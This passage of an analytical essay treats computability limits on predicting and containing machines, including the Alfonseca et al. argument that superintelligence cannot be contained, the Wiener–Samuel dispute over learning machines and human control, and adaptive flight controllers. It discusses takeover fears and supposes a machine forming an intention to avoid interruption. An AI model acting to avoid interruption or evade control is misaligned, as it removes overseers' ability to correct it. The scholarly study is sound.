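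The argument about waiting times applies to every trial-and-error machine for the halting problem. If a machine's settling time had a computable bound b, an ordinary program could decide whether p halts by computing g(p, b(p)), the machine's answer at stage b(p). In general, a question has a trial-and-error procedure with a computable bound on its settling time exactly when an ordinary program can answer it.

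People can still find the bound for particular groups of programs, such as Turing machines with two symbols and five working states that start on a blank tape. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) describes one such machine, found by Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock in 1989, that stops after 47,176,870 steps. In 2024, 35 years after it was found, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that no five-state machine stops later than that. So if the display for a five-state machine still shows "no" at step 47,176,871, it will show "no" for ever. With six states, a machine found in 2010 runs for more than 10^36,534 steps before it stops, and people have since found others that run far longer. For every number of states, there is a longest run among the machines that stop, but no single program can calculate its length for every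 number of states.

A revising machine is unpredictable in a fairly narrow sense. Because g is computable, anyone with a copy of the machine and its input can work out what it will display at any step they name, such as step 10,000, and can inspect every step on the way. They can't in general foresee whether the display will ever change after that. They can also switch the machine off whenever they like, whether or not they know its answer is final.

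Problems arise when people act on an answer that the machine later changes. Suppose an engineer asks the machine whether a long calculation will ever finish. The display shows "no" at step 39, so she deletes the calculation, which would have finished at step 40. Even full control over the machine can't bring the calculation back. If she had only paused it, she could have resumed it with almost no loss when the answer changed.

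### A limit on the number of changes

Some revising machines can change an answer only a limited number of times. Putnam called a question a k-trial predicate if some machine answers it with at most k changes, where k is the same for every input. The halting machine has k = 1. An example with k = 2 is the question of whether a backup program will finish and a monitoring program will run for ever. The machine starts with "no". If the backup finishes while the monitor is still running, the machine changes its answer to "yes", and if the monitor later stops, it changes back to "no". Putnam proved that the k-trial predicates are exactly the combinations, using "and", "or" and "not", of questions like halting, where a machine can always eventually confirm a "yes" answer.

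A limit on how many times a machine can change its answer helps once the machine has used all its changes. Everyone knows that the display for the backup is final after its second change. Before then, they can't tell from the limit whether or when the remaining changes will come. The halting machine can change its answer only once, yet no program can calculate how long to wait for that change.

Knowing exactly how many times a machine will change its answer would be much more useful than knowing an upper limit. A machine could, for example, run ten programs and count how many stop, starting at 0 and adding 1 each time one does. When the count reaches 7, an observer who knows only that it will change at most ten times has to keep waiting. If the observer knew that exactly seven programs would stop, they could switch the machine off at that point, certain that the other three run forever. But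 no general method can calculate this number, because knowing it would let us work out whether each of the ten programs halts.

A limit on changes caps some costs. If a firm spends £200 reversing a decision each time an answer changes, a machine limited to two changes (k = 2) can cost it at most £400 a question. But until both changes have happened, the firm can't tell when it is safe to spend the rest of the £400 on something else.

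### Kugel's reading of initiative

The computer scientist Peter Kugel thought the extra power of these machines was what Turing meant by initiative. In 2002 he argued that computers limited to computing can only fake intelligence, that Turing believed this too, and that computers need enough initiative to do more than compute. Kugel used "computation" to mean a process that gives one result for each input and signals when it has done so.

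Kugel's main example is learning from examples. Somebody tells a machine that 2, 4 and 6 are "gleeks", a word he made up, and that 1, 3 and 5 are not. Infinitely many rules fit these six examples. "Even numbers" is the obvious one, but a machine that has to commit to it can't change its answer if 8 turns out not to be a gleek. Waiting for more examples doesn't solve the problem, because infinitely many rules will fit those as well.

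Kugel's alternative is a machine that goes down a fixed list of rules and always outputs the first one that fits every example so far. Suppose the list begins like this:

1. Every number is a gleek.
2. The even numbers are gleeks.
3. The even numbers below 8 are gleeks.

When told that 1 is not a gleek, the machine rejects the first rule and outputs the second. It keeps the second rule until told that 8 is not a gleek, then outputs the third. If every number eventually appears as an example and the list contains a correct rule, the machine will reach a correct rule and keep it, because every wrong rule before it conflicts with some example and a correct rule conflicts with none. If the first correct rule is in place n, the machine changes its output at most n − 1 times. A user who doesn't know n can't tell whether the current rule is final.

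Kugel acknowledged that the method has limits. Each rule on the list must give an answer for every number, because the machine would wait for ever on a rule that gave none. But no program can list all such rules and no others, so there are some rules the machine can't learn. Working blindly through a list can also be too slow to be practical.

In 2005, Kugel acknowledged that without finality, users can trust a machine's results only tentatively, much as scientists accept a theory until an observation disproves it. He thought the halting machine's "no" answers would be useless for finding faults in programs. He discussed whether people can trust the answers, but not whether they could stop or correct a machine that acted on one. The engineer's deleted calculation shows that these are separate questions.

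A sceptic can object that any deadline removes the extra power. If somebody needs an answer by step 1,000,000, an ordinary program can run the same procedure for that many steps, print the current answer and stop. Its answer will match the one the revising machine displays at that step. Since people only see finite runs, they never see a revising machine do anything that ordinary computation couldn't do. Kugel could reply that the endless procedure eventually gets every halting question right, while every version with a computable deadline gets some of them wrong for good. This is true, but it doesn't help anyone who needs an answer by a fixed time. Kugel himself thought that existing computers may already have all the machinery they need and that people would only have to use it differently. The difference between computing and his kind of initiative is then whether the user takes the machine's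 first output or its last as the result.

Kugel's thesis has some support as an interpretation of Turing. Some arguments against machine intelligence rest on Gödel's theorem, which concerns the limits of formal proof. Turing wrote in the 1948 report that these arguments assume a machine that makes no errors, and that intelligence doesn't require this. A machine that guesses and corrects itself fits that remark well. But Turing's direct method was to program initiative into an ordinary computer, and the searches he gave as examples end when the machine finds a suitable number. Neither goes beyond computation, so Kugel probably treats initiative as more exotic than Turing did.

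### Ammon's creative machines

Ammon (2010), in *Informal Concepts in Machines*, also looks for initiative beyond what any given Turing machine can do, but he gets there by a different route. He starts from any mechanically generated list f₁, f₂, f₃, … of functions that turn every whole number into another whole number, and defines a new one:

g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1

The new function, g, can't be on the list, because it differs from f₁ at the number 1, from f₂ at the number 2, and so on. In Ammon's example, each function fₙ always gives n, so g(n) = n + 1. Putting g at the front of the list and repeating the construction produces another function, whose values starting at n = 1 are 3, 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on. This function isn't on the longer list either.

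Ammon calls a machine "creative" if it can go beyond any given list or formal system in this way. He suggests that Turing's initiative consists of running a "self-developing procedure", which starts from a programming language and builds each new version of itself from the previous one and its experience. Such a machine may revise everything it knows except the language. In *Informal Physical Reasoning Processes* (2016), Ammon describes the core of initiative as a mind's reference to itself as a whole. In his account, a system perceives the text of a program, perhaps through a camera, and this causes it to apply a construction like the one above to that program.

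Every step of this is mechanical, though, so an ordinary program can repeat the steps forever, adding a new function to the list each time. All the functions it ever produces then belong to one mechanically generated list, and that list is also missing a function, which the program never reaches. Ammon's machine gets past this point only if somebody gives it the whole list as input.

In *Beyond Turing Machines*, Ammon (2009) makes the environment essential, since his systems change their own finite descriptions by interacting with it. He reports that Prasse and Rittgen objected to an earlier proposal by Peter Wegner on the grounds that interacting machines can still compute only the functions that ordinary machines can. Ammon claims only that nobody can write down a complete description of a creative system in advance. He doesn't claim to refute the Church–Turing thesis that a Turing machine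 can calculate anything a person can calculate by a fixed mechanical method.

Even with the full program of an interacting system, a person can't predict its future outputs without knowing its future inputs. The same is true of a thermostat, so this kind of unpredictability doesn't make a system creative.

### The same limits for programs that give one answer

Machines that revise their outputs are not alone in being hard to predict, because the behavior of programs that never revise anything can't be predicted in general either. Suppose the owner of a payroll program wants to know whether it will ever pay anyone twice. A programmer could have written it to run an unrelated calculation and then pay the first clerk twice, so that it pays someone twice if and only if the calculation stops. A checker that could answer the owner's question for every possible payroll program could therefore solve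 the halting problem, so no such checker exists.

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved a general limit on checking what programs compute, meaning which outputs they give for which inputs. If some programs have a property of this kind and others don't, no program can decide for every program whether it has the property. Particular cases can still be decided, as Fox (2024) emphasises in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. For example, if a short payroll program goes through a list of distinct names once, paying each person and deleting the name, an accountant can verify in a few minutes that it pays nobody twice. Rice's theorem also doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as its length.

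The halting machine can be broken down into programs that give only one answer for each input. For a given program p, one such program takes a number t, runs p for t steps, prints 1 if p has stopped and 0 if it hasn't, and then stops. Deciding whether it prints 1 for some t is the halting problem. The halting machine does the same work for t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, revising its displayed answer to match the latest result.

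An ordinary program can also keep people waiting. For example, a program might run p, print "yes" if p stops, and otherwise print nothing. At step 39, someone watching it run program A sees a blank screen, while the revising machine shows "no". Both observers know only that A hasn't stopped yet. The revising machine adds a provisional guess, which does no harm unless somebody mistakes it for a final answer. But when an ordinary program can settle a question in reasonable time, it has an advantage, because its user knows when to act.

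Letting a machine rewrite its own code doesn't enlarge what it can compute either. Here is a small program that does so:

1. Print A.
2. Replace line 1 with "Print B".
3. Go back to line 1.

Suppose a program that rewrites its own instructions prints A once and then B forever. A program whose instructions never change can do the same with one memory cell that contains A at the start. It prints the letter in the cell, writes B in the cell, and repeats these two steps.

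A universal machine can run any self-modifying program from a copy in memory. When one of the program's instructions overwrites another, only the copy changes, and the universal machine's own table of rules stays the same. So any question about what a self-modifying program will do, given the same inputs, is also a question about a fixed program, and undecidability can't be a problem unique to self-modification.

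The fixed and self-modifying programs behave identically, but an engineer needs to review them differently. In the fixed version, she can see that the program prints the letter stored in a cell and also writes to that cell, so she won't expect A every time. In the self-modifying version, she might read and approve the instruction "Print A", which the program overwrites after one use. Reading a program's initial instructions is a poor way to review it if it can overwrite them.

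### The argument that nobody can contain a superintelligence

Alfonseca and his co-authors used the halting problem to argue that people can't contain a superintelligence, by which they mean a machine far more intelligent than the best human minds. They circulated the argument in 2016 and published it in a journal in 2021. They assume a best case, in which people have written perfectly reliable control strategies in a precise programming language, and ask whether that would guarantee containment.

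Containment in their sense requires two functions. Harm(R, D) takes a program R and an input D, which can be as complicated as the state of the world, and determines whether running R on D will harm people. Control(R, D) then lets R run if and only if it won't. To show that Harm is impossible, Alfonseca and colleagues construct a program called HaltHarm, which takes any Turing machine T and any input I and does the following:

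1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.

HaltHarm uses the same construction as the earlier payroll program. Running T hurts nobody, because a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world, so HaltHarm harms people if and only if T stops. If Harm worked for every program, applying it to HaltHarm would determine whether T stops, which would solve the halting problem. So no program can compute Harm, and no program can do what Control is supposed to do.

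This applies to superintelligence on the assumptions that a superintelligent machine can simulate a universal Turing machine, that its input may include anything the Turing machine can run, and that at least one of its operations harms people.

The proof rules out a single checker that can handle every program, but it leaves open whether a particular program can be checked. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) also notes that the result holds only for arbitrary programs, though it concludes on other grounds that powerful AI can't be confined.

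Control also has to meet a very strict standard, since it must block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. A more cautious guard could allow only programs that come with a formal proof that they are harmless. Checking a formal proof always finishes, so the halting problem is no obstacle. This guard never admits a harmful program, provided the proof uses a correct description of harm and of the world. The undecidability result implies only that the guard will block some harmless programs. A system could apply the same policy to changes in its own code.

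Alfonseca and colleagues expect very little useful AI to get past such a guard. They write that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program has the properties people want, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, and they mention train scheduling as a use. A superintelligence that helped with epidemics or climate change would need a general-purpose programming language and information about the whole world. The language is a minor obstacle, because programmers can write the simple payroll program in a general-purpose language and still verify it. The input is a much bigger obstacle, because a proof that a program won't hurt people has to contain a mathematical account of people and of what hurts them, and nobody has one.

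The assumptions that "Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" makes about superintelligence also fit machines that nobody worries about much. A laptop with enough memory can simulate a universal machine, and if it controls a drug pump, it can harm people. The paper even quotes Turing's comparison of a disciplined clerk to a universal machine, and by its standard the clerk would also be impossible to contain. It acknowledges part of this, noting that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee and are confident for practical purposes that nothing terrible will happen. It says that this confidence wouldn't obviously carry over to a superintelligence, and that computability theory can't settle the matter. That seems right, so the case for worrying about superintelligence has to rest on what such a machine could do and would try to do, which the paper's theorem doesn't address.

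Fox doubts that Rice's theorem applies to some of the traits people care about. He distinguishes semantic traits, which depend only on a machine's outputs for each input, from syntactic traits, which also depend on how the machine works, including how long it takes. By Rice's theorem, a semantic trait is undecidable unless every machine has it or none does. Fox proves that a trait with a built-in time limit is syntactic, because a programmer can always slow a machine down without changing its outputs. Alfonseca and colleagues had used Rice's theorem to argue that people may not know when a superintelligence has arrived. Fox answers that a version of ChatGPT that took a year to reply to each query would hardly seem intelligent. If intelligence includes a time limit, Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it, and whether it is decidable remains unproven.

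This removes one proof that a test is impossible, but it doesn't provide a test. Syntactic traits can also be undecidable. For example, no program can decide whether an arbitrary machine has an even number of states and stops on every input, although counting the states is easy.

Putting a time limit on the question helps more. Suppose people want to know only whether R will call HarmHumans() within its first million steps on a given input. A checker can simulate those steps in isolation and see whether the call occurs. But the simulation takes about as long as the run itself, covers one input at a time, and has to include whatever the outside world would have sent back to R. If the limit is 10^36,534 steps, the question is still decidable in principle, but the simulation couldn't finish within a human lifetime.

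Nobody can say in general whether HaltHarm will reach HarmHumans(), but an operator may not need to know in advance. An operator who runs the program one step at a time can see when HarmHumans() is the next instruction and switch the program off. This works for every T, including those whose halting nobody has been able to prove or disprove. However, it requires that the harmful operation be labelled and that the operator have time to act after reading the label and before the harm starts. In a real system, the harmful step may look like any other payment or message, and it may finish before anyone has read it.

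## Learning machines and the dispute between Wiener and Samuel

An operator can stop a harmful step only if they recognise it in time. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this point central to a warning about automation. His main example was a program that played checkers (draughts in Britain). Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the program, published a refutation four months later. The two men mostly agreed about what the program did but disagreed about what its success meant for human control.

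### How the checkers program revised its play

A game of checkers involves about 10^40 possible choices, according to Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, an article for Fortune magazine, so no computer could go through them all. Samuel's program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached. The score was a weighted sum of features of the board:

score = w₁ × (lead in pieces) + w₂ × (lead in available moves) + …

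A high score was good for the program. It chose its moves on the assumption that its opponent would always choose the reply with the lowest score.

Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, tried two ways of making the program learn. In the first, it stored about 53,000 positions with their scores. If a search three moves deep ended at a stored position whose score came from another search three moves deep, the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. In the second, it changed the weights it used to score positions. The program compared the score it gave a position without searching with the score it got by searching ahead. A large difference suggested that the weights were wrong.

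Here is one such update with made-up numbers. Suppose the weights are 4 for pieces and 1 for available moves, and the program is one piece ahead but has two fewer moves than its opponent. At first sight the position scores 4 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 2. The program then looks ahead. It has two possible moves, and the opponent has two replies to each:

| Program's move | Score after first reply | Score after second reply | Worst case |
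|---|---|---|---|
| Advance on the left | 3 | −2 | −2 |
| Advance on the right | 1 | −3 | −3 |

The best result the program can be sure of is −2, so its first score was too high by 4. A simple rule is to add 0.1 × error × feature to each weight, where the error is −2 − 2 = −4:

- new weight for pieces = 4 + 0.1 × (−4) × 1 = 3.6
- new weight for available moves = 1 + 0.1 × (−4) × (−2) = 1.8

The position now scores 3.6 × 1 + 1.8 × (−2) = 0, which is closer to −2. Samuel's own formula was more complicated, but it started from the same comparison.

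This small change can alter how the program plays. Suppose it later has to choose between being one piece ahead with two fewer moves and being level on pieces with one extra move. The old weights give these positions scores of 2 and 1, so the program would take the piece, but the new weights give them 0 and 1.8, so it would choose the extra move. An opponent who has learned to expect it to take pieces would now predict the wrong move.

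The deeper search in this method uses the same weights it is supposed to correct, so the shallow and deep evaluations could agree even when the program played badly. Samuel therefore had two versions of the program play each other. Version A changed its weights after each move, while version B kept the same weights for a whole game. If A won, the program copied A's weights to B. If A didn't win, the program scrambled A's weights and tried again. This was an early acceptance test, because B received only weights that had won a game.

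Samuel specified the rules of checkers, the list of features, and how the program searched and learned. He also gave the program what he called a sense of direction by lowering a score slightly for each move it lay in the future, so that the program preferred a quick win to a slow one. The program had to learn the weights of the features, including their signs, which meant finding out whether each feature was good or bad. After eight or ten hours of play, it was better at checkers than he was.

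Samuel's checkers program wasn't a great player. Good amateurs found the version that changed its weights "tricky but beatable", and Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that even a much improved program couldn't outplay masters. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, his work nevertheless gave people the false impression that checkers was solved.

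In his 1950 paper, Turing gave a simple answer to the puzzle of how a machine can modify itself. The rules for learning stay the same, and the rules that learning changes are only meant to hold for a time. Samuel's program fits this well. Turing thought that a learning machine's teacher could partly predict its behavior but would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" it. Samuel knew more than that because he could print out and read the weights. He still couldn't have foreseen most of the program's moves, but he could predict that every move would be legal and that the program would rarely give away a piece for nothing.

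### Wiener's warning

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) described the common view that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in, which is close to Lovelace's objection. He noted that people often took this to mean they could interfere with any machine whenever they liked. He rejected both ideas for several reasons.

The first reason was that machines had begun to learn. A machine that always scores moves with the same weights has what Wiener called a rigid policy. He later compared playing such a machine to playing chess by post, where players know each other only from their written moves but still form an idea of each other's character. Wiener explained in *God and Golem, Inc.* that a trick that has worked once against a rigid player will always work. A learning player goes back over its games and looks for weights that would have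 fitted the wins better than the losses. It might change the relative importance of commanding the board, mobility and pieces from 9:4:4 to 10:3:2, and the old trick may then fail. A more advanced machine might also learn how far back in its record to look. Wiener saw no particular limit to the number of such levels of learning, though he thought it futile to look for a policy that was best at all of them.

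Wiener concluded that Samuel's checkers program had escaped its author's "completely effective control" by beating him. This is true only in a weak sense, because although Samuel could no longer decide who won, he could still stop a game, restore earlier weights or erase the program.

Wiener's next point is much stronger, and it doesn't depend on learning. He granted that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build eventually. But machines work faster than people, so people may not understand what a machine did until long after it has finished. Similarly, by the time a driver sees a wall and brakes, the car may already have hit it.

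Being able to stop a machine isn't enough, because somebody has to know when to stop it. Wiener compared this problem to ataxia, a disorder of coordination. Some patients with ataxia have healthy muscles and motor nerves but can't stand up because they get no information about the position of their limbs. Similarly, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

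We can write the condition for control as a simple inequality. If a machine begins to do something harmful, a person can prevent the worst of it only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop the machine < time until the harm is irreversible

Suppose the factory makes 10,000 more bottles a day than it sells, and the owner can afford to lose the cost of 300,000. He has 30 days to shut it down. If he sees the stock figures only every 90 days, he may be too late, even though his off switch works in a second.

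Wiener argued that since people may be unable to intervene, they should make quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want. He illustrated the danger with stories about magic, such as W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener feared something similar from machines that learned to fight wars by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

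Wiener also compared intelligent machines to slaves. An owner wants a slave who is intelligent enough to help but who also obeys, and Wiener wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters. He thought that more capable machines would bring closer the takeover that the novelist Samuel Butler had predicted in the nineteenth century.

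Turing had cited Butler for the same purpose in about 1951. In his talk "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", he said that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, and at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In his BBC talk of May 1951, he also considered keeping them subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". By Wiener's argument about the factory owner, this might be hard because people may not know which moments are strategic.

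### Samuel's refutation

Samuel replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960 that a machine is not a genie, doesn't work by magic, has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out only what someone has put in. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints the sentence. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* gives it with the words "Wiener to the contrary" in the middle, so Samuel clearly meant it as a direct denial.

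Samuel's main argument was that a machine's apparent intentions are either the programmer's own, specified in advance, or subsidiary ones that the machine derives from these by rules the programmer specified. In the checkers program, Samuel supplied the intention to win. An intention to keep more moves available would be subsidiary, because the program itself determined that this helps it win.

By 1964 Samuel expected programs that changed their own rules, changed how they changed them, and designed more powerful machines. But he told Burck that a machine could do none of this until somebody had shown it how to proceed, so people would have to understand more than the machine did and would "necessarily be on top". He allowed one exception, a machine as complex as the brain that might act independently, but thought this about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night.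 In the 1960 passage he wrote that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or think that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

Samuel didn't change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly twenty years later, commenting on Wiener's papers in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and that Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified. Two decades without a catastrophe count against anyone who expected one soon, but they count less against Wiener's argument, because he set no date and was writing about machines that were faster and learned more than most computers of 1981.

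In these comments, Samuel also conceded that machines could carry out human mistakes, though he objected to blaming the machines for them. He preferred a paper from the early 1950s in which Wiener had written that the dangers of machines come from "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not from an independent will. In the revised version of his comments that he sent to the editor, Samuel (1981) added that this conclusion was still valid. In another draft, he complained that people who followed Wiener were "flaying the computer for man's failings".

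### Whether the refutation answers the warning

Samuel's claim that nothing comes out which nobody has put in runs into Turing's distinction between giving a machine orders and knowing what they will lead to. Wiener granted that in one sense the programmer had built in all the program's intelligence, but replied that if Samuel had foreseen all its new habits, he should have had no trouble beating it. That isn't true of every game, because nobody can beat a perfect player of noughts and crosses however well they know its habits. But the checkers program was far from perfect, and Wiener reports that Samuel could beat it again after some instruction and practice. (Burck wrote in 1964 that the machine consistently beat him, so it isn't clear how long this lasted.)

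A program that learns from its games also picks up some of its habits from its opponents, as Wiener pointed out. Someone who deliberately played badly against it might teach it bad habits that Samuel never intended. Those habits would still come from a person, though not the one responsible for the machine.

Samuel was right that the program had no will, but most of Wiener's argument doesn't require one. Wiener's magic is dangerous because it carries out requests literally, and his bottle factory ruins its owner by doing exactly what he specified. If all of a machine's intentions derive from what people specify, a mistake in the specification will carry over into everything the machine derives from it. Samuel's account of subsidiary intentions therefore explains Wiener's worry about purposes quite well and gives no reason to dismiss it.

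The refutation is stronger against Wiener's comparison with slaves, which is an analogy with little argument behind it. A Greek slave had wishes of his own before anybody bought him, and a reason to resent his owner. Samuel's program got better at checkers without becoming any harder to turn off, so skill and obedience don't always conflict. But one checkers program is weak evidence that they never do. A machine might have a subsidiary intention to avoid interruption if interruption would hinder its goal and it could affect whether people interrupt it. Samuel's program couldn't affect that, because it could only move pieces on a board.

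Samuel's point about the origin of intentions doesn't answer the argument about time. A driver whoChose the destination and built the car can still see the wall too late. Samuel himself attributed his program's success to its memory, accuracy and speed, which let it do in seconds an analysis that would take a person years, according to Burck. This is very close to Wiener's point about machines outpacing human understanding. Samuel also argued that people's control over machines would grow with their understanding, but understanding that takes years of research to develop doesn't help someone who has ten seconds to react.

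Samuel's work on checkers may have made the problem easy to overlook. Nothing in the game required him to step in quickly, so he could leave the computer running overnight, and at worst it would lose some games. No one could safely leave a military system unsupervised in this way. Burck reports a warning by David Johnson and Arthur Kobler that such systems might react too fast for the people nominally in charge to make any decision. Burck thought the warning one-sided, but he replied that experts were already studying the problem of speed, and didn't argue that a machine without a will couldn't cause it.

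Wiener overstated his case when he wrote that, to ward off disaster, our understanding of machines should develop at the same pace as their performance. The factory owner doesn't need to understand how his program schedules production. If he counts the bottles every week and takes two days to decide, he can stop production within nine days, with at most 90,000 unsold bottles. He only has to measure the right thing often enough, and the patient with ataxia lacks only such measurements.

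Learning makes this harder. With a rigid program, the owner could watch for a year, find that it never overproduces in winter, and reasonably stop counting from December to March. If the program changes its policy, last winter's record may no longer apply, just as an old trick may stop working against a checkers program that learns. The owner then has to keep counting or hold the policy fixed between tests, as Samuel did with version B.

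## Controllers that retune themselves while running

Samuel could freeze one version of his checkers program while he tested another, but a flight controller can't be paused in mid-air for testing. Engineers have still built flight controllers that change their own settings throughout a flight. They call this adaptive control, and a timeline by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) traces it back to the 1950s. In some cases they can prove before take-off that the system will remain stable as the controller adapts, without knowing which settings it will end up with.

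### A proof that doesn't need the final setting

Suppose x is the number of degrees by which an aircraft's nose points away from where it should, and x' is the rate at which x changes:

x' = ax + u

Here u is the controller's correction, and a is a property of the aircraft that nobody has measured. If a is positive, the error grows by itself. The controller pushes back in proportion to the error, so u = −kx, where k is called the gain. Together these give

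x' = (a − k)x

With a = 1 and no correction, the error doubles every 0.7 seconds. With k = 3 it halves every 0.35 seconds. An engineer who knew a would simply choose a larger k. One who doesn't can let the controller raise k for as long as there is an error:

k' = γx²

The constant γ sets how fast k rises. Since x² is never negative, k never falls.

To prove that this works, engineers use a method named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. They look for a quantity that behaves like stored energy, in that it can't be negative and never increases. Let k* = a + m, where m is any positive number. This is a gain that would work, and the engineer needs to know only that it exists. The quantity is

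V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ)

and its rate of change is

V' = x·x' + (k − k*)·k'/γ = (a − k)x² + (k − k*)x² = (a − k*)x² = −mx²

The current gain k cancels out. V never increases, so neither x nor k can grow without limit. V also can't fall below zero, so the total of mx² over all time can't exceed V's starting value. This alone would still allow x to have brief spikes for ever, provided they became ever narrower. Barbalat's lemma, which *Adaptive Control* (Lavretsky, 2024) teaches alongside Lyapunov's method, rules out such spikes because x can't change arbitrarily fast while x and k are bounded, so x goes to zero.

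The gain need not go to k*. Dividing x' by k' and integrating gives its final value, where x₀ and k₀ are the starting error and gain:

final k = a + √((k₀ − a)² + γx₀²)

For γ = 10 and a starting gain of 0, this gives:

| a | Starting error | Final gain | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 7.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 10.0 | 0 |

An engineer can fill in the fourth column without knowing a, though not the third. A rough idea of a is also enough to bound the error along the way. If a is at most 3 and the error starts at 1, the same equations show that the error never exceeds about 1.4. The engineer can therefore predict the behaviour that matters to the pilot, even though the policy changes throughout and its final form is unknown.

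### How the gain drifts

The proof assumes that the controller measures x exactly and that its corrections take effect at once. Real sensors are noisy, and the actuators that move the control surfaces are slow. Here is a simplified example of what can happen as a result.

Suppose noise keeps the root mean square of the measured error (the square root of its average squared value) at about 0.1 even when the nose is almost perfectly on target. The noise is positive as often as it is negative, but the update rule squares it, so the positive and negative values don't cancel. With γ = 10, the gain rises by 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 a second and never stops. Engineers call this parameter drift.

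Now let a = 1, and let each correction pass through two actuator stages in a row, each with a lag of 0.05 seconds. For a fixed gain, the motion depends on the roots of

(s − 1)(0.05s + 1)² + k = 0

which multiplies out to

0.0025s³ + 0.0975s² + 0.9s + (k − 1) = 0

By the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, a standard test for cubics, errors die away if all the coefficients are positive and the product of the middle two exceeds the product of the outer two. This requires k > 1 and 0.0975 × 0.9 > 0.0025(k − 1), so k must stay between 1 and 36.1. Starting from 3 and rising by 0.1 a second, the gain reaches the upper limit after about 331 seconds. The nose then begins to swing about three times a second, with each swing larger than the last. The update rule makes this worse, because larger errors raise the gain faster.

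For most of those five and a half minutes, someone watching only the error would think the aircraft was flying well and miss the gain climbing steadily for no good reason. With a cap at k = 20, the gain reaches 20 after 170 seconds and stays there, which prevents the instability.

The lags would do little harm without the noise. After a starting error of 1, the formula for the final gain gives about 4.7, far below the limit. The failure occurs only when lags and noise are both present and the rule keeps adding up small errors.

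### Rohrs's counterexamples

In the early 1980s many control theorists had proofs of the kind above for much more elaborate controllers. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983), Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues examined what happens when the real system has fast behaviour that the designer's model omits, and when something disturbs the measured output. They found two "infinite-gain operators" in the equations for the errors and the controller's settings, so a signal of limited size can push the settings up without limit, as the noise does in the simplified example.

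The best-known example from Rohrs and his colleagues is a controller designed for a process with a single lag of one second. The real process has an extra part that behaves much like two more lags of about 0.07 seconds each. Though short, these lags make the real process unstable when a fixed feedback gain exceeds about 17. Rohrs and his colleagues gave the controller a command that oscillated at 16.1 radians a second, or about 2.6 cycles a second. At that frequency the lags delay the response by half a cycle, so corrections make the error worse. The controller's gains kept rising until the system went unstable. A steady oscillation in the measurement could have the same effect at any frequency.

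The proofs were still valid for the systems they described, but Rohrs and his colleagues disputed whether anyone could rely on the proofs in a real design, since every real system has some behaviour that its model omits. By the time Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) published the work in a journal, it had caused so much discussion that the editor printed a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström after it.

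In the IEEE Control Systems Society's timeline, various modifications to keep adaptive controllers stable appear in the years around the dispute, but guaranteed safety margins appear only much later. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues proved that controllers which keep their settings within fixed bounds are robust to unmodelled behaviour. Their proof covers linear systems whose properties don't change with time and whose internal states can all be measured. Many aircraft fit that description only approximately, and only for short parts of a flight.

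### The loss of X-15-3

Years before Rohrs's paper, an adaptive controller played a part in a fatal accident. The X-15 was an American rocket plane launched in midair from a B-52 bomber. It made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968. At the top of a flight, the air was so thin that the tail surfaces had almost no effect, while lower down a small movement of them had a large effect. Two of the three aircraft had fixed gains that the pilot could select. The third, X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96.

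The MH-96, the flight controller on the X-15-3, raised its gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, then adjusted it to keep the oscillation below a preset size. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that this gave the pilot nearly the same response to the stick in almost all aerodynamic conditions, without requiring the designers to know the aircraft's aerodynamics accurately. The self-tuning therefore made the aircraft more predictable to its pilot. Pilots rated the X-15-3 about the same as the fixed-gain aircraft in most phases of flight and better in very thin air.

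The steadiness also made it harder for pilots to notice changes in the aircraft. An ordinary aircraft tilts a little when its landing gear comes down, so the pilot knows that the lever has worked. The MH-96 cancelled that tilt, and pilots were uneasy about losing the cue. They also generally didn't notice when an electronic component failed in flight, partly because the gain adjusted to compensate.

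The gain was also wrong much of the time. Sharp commands from the pilot or electrical noise could drive it too low. During descent from high altitude, it could stay too high because slack in the mechanical linkage kept the warning oscillation from appearing. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. The same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so when they were already moving as fast as they could to control pitch, they could not also control roll.

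Major Michael Adams took off in X-15-3 on 15 November 1967. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give the sequence, here in minutes and seconds after the release from the B-52:

| Time | Event |
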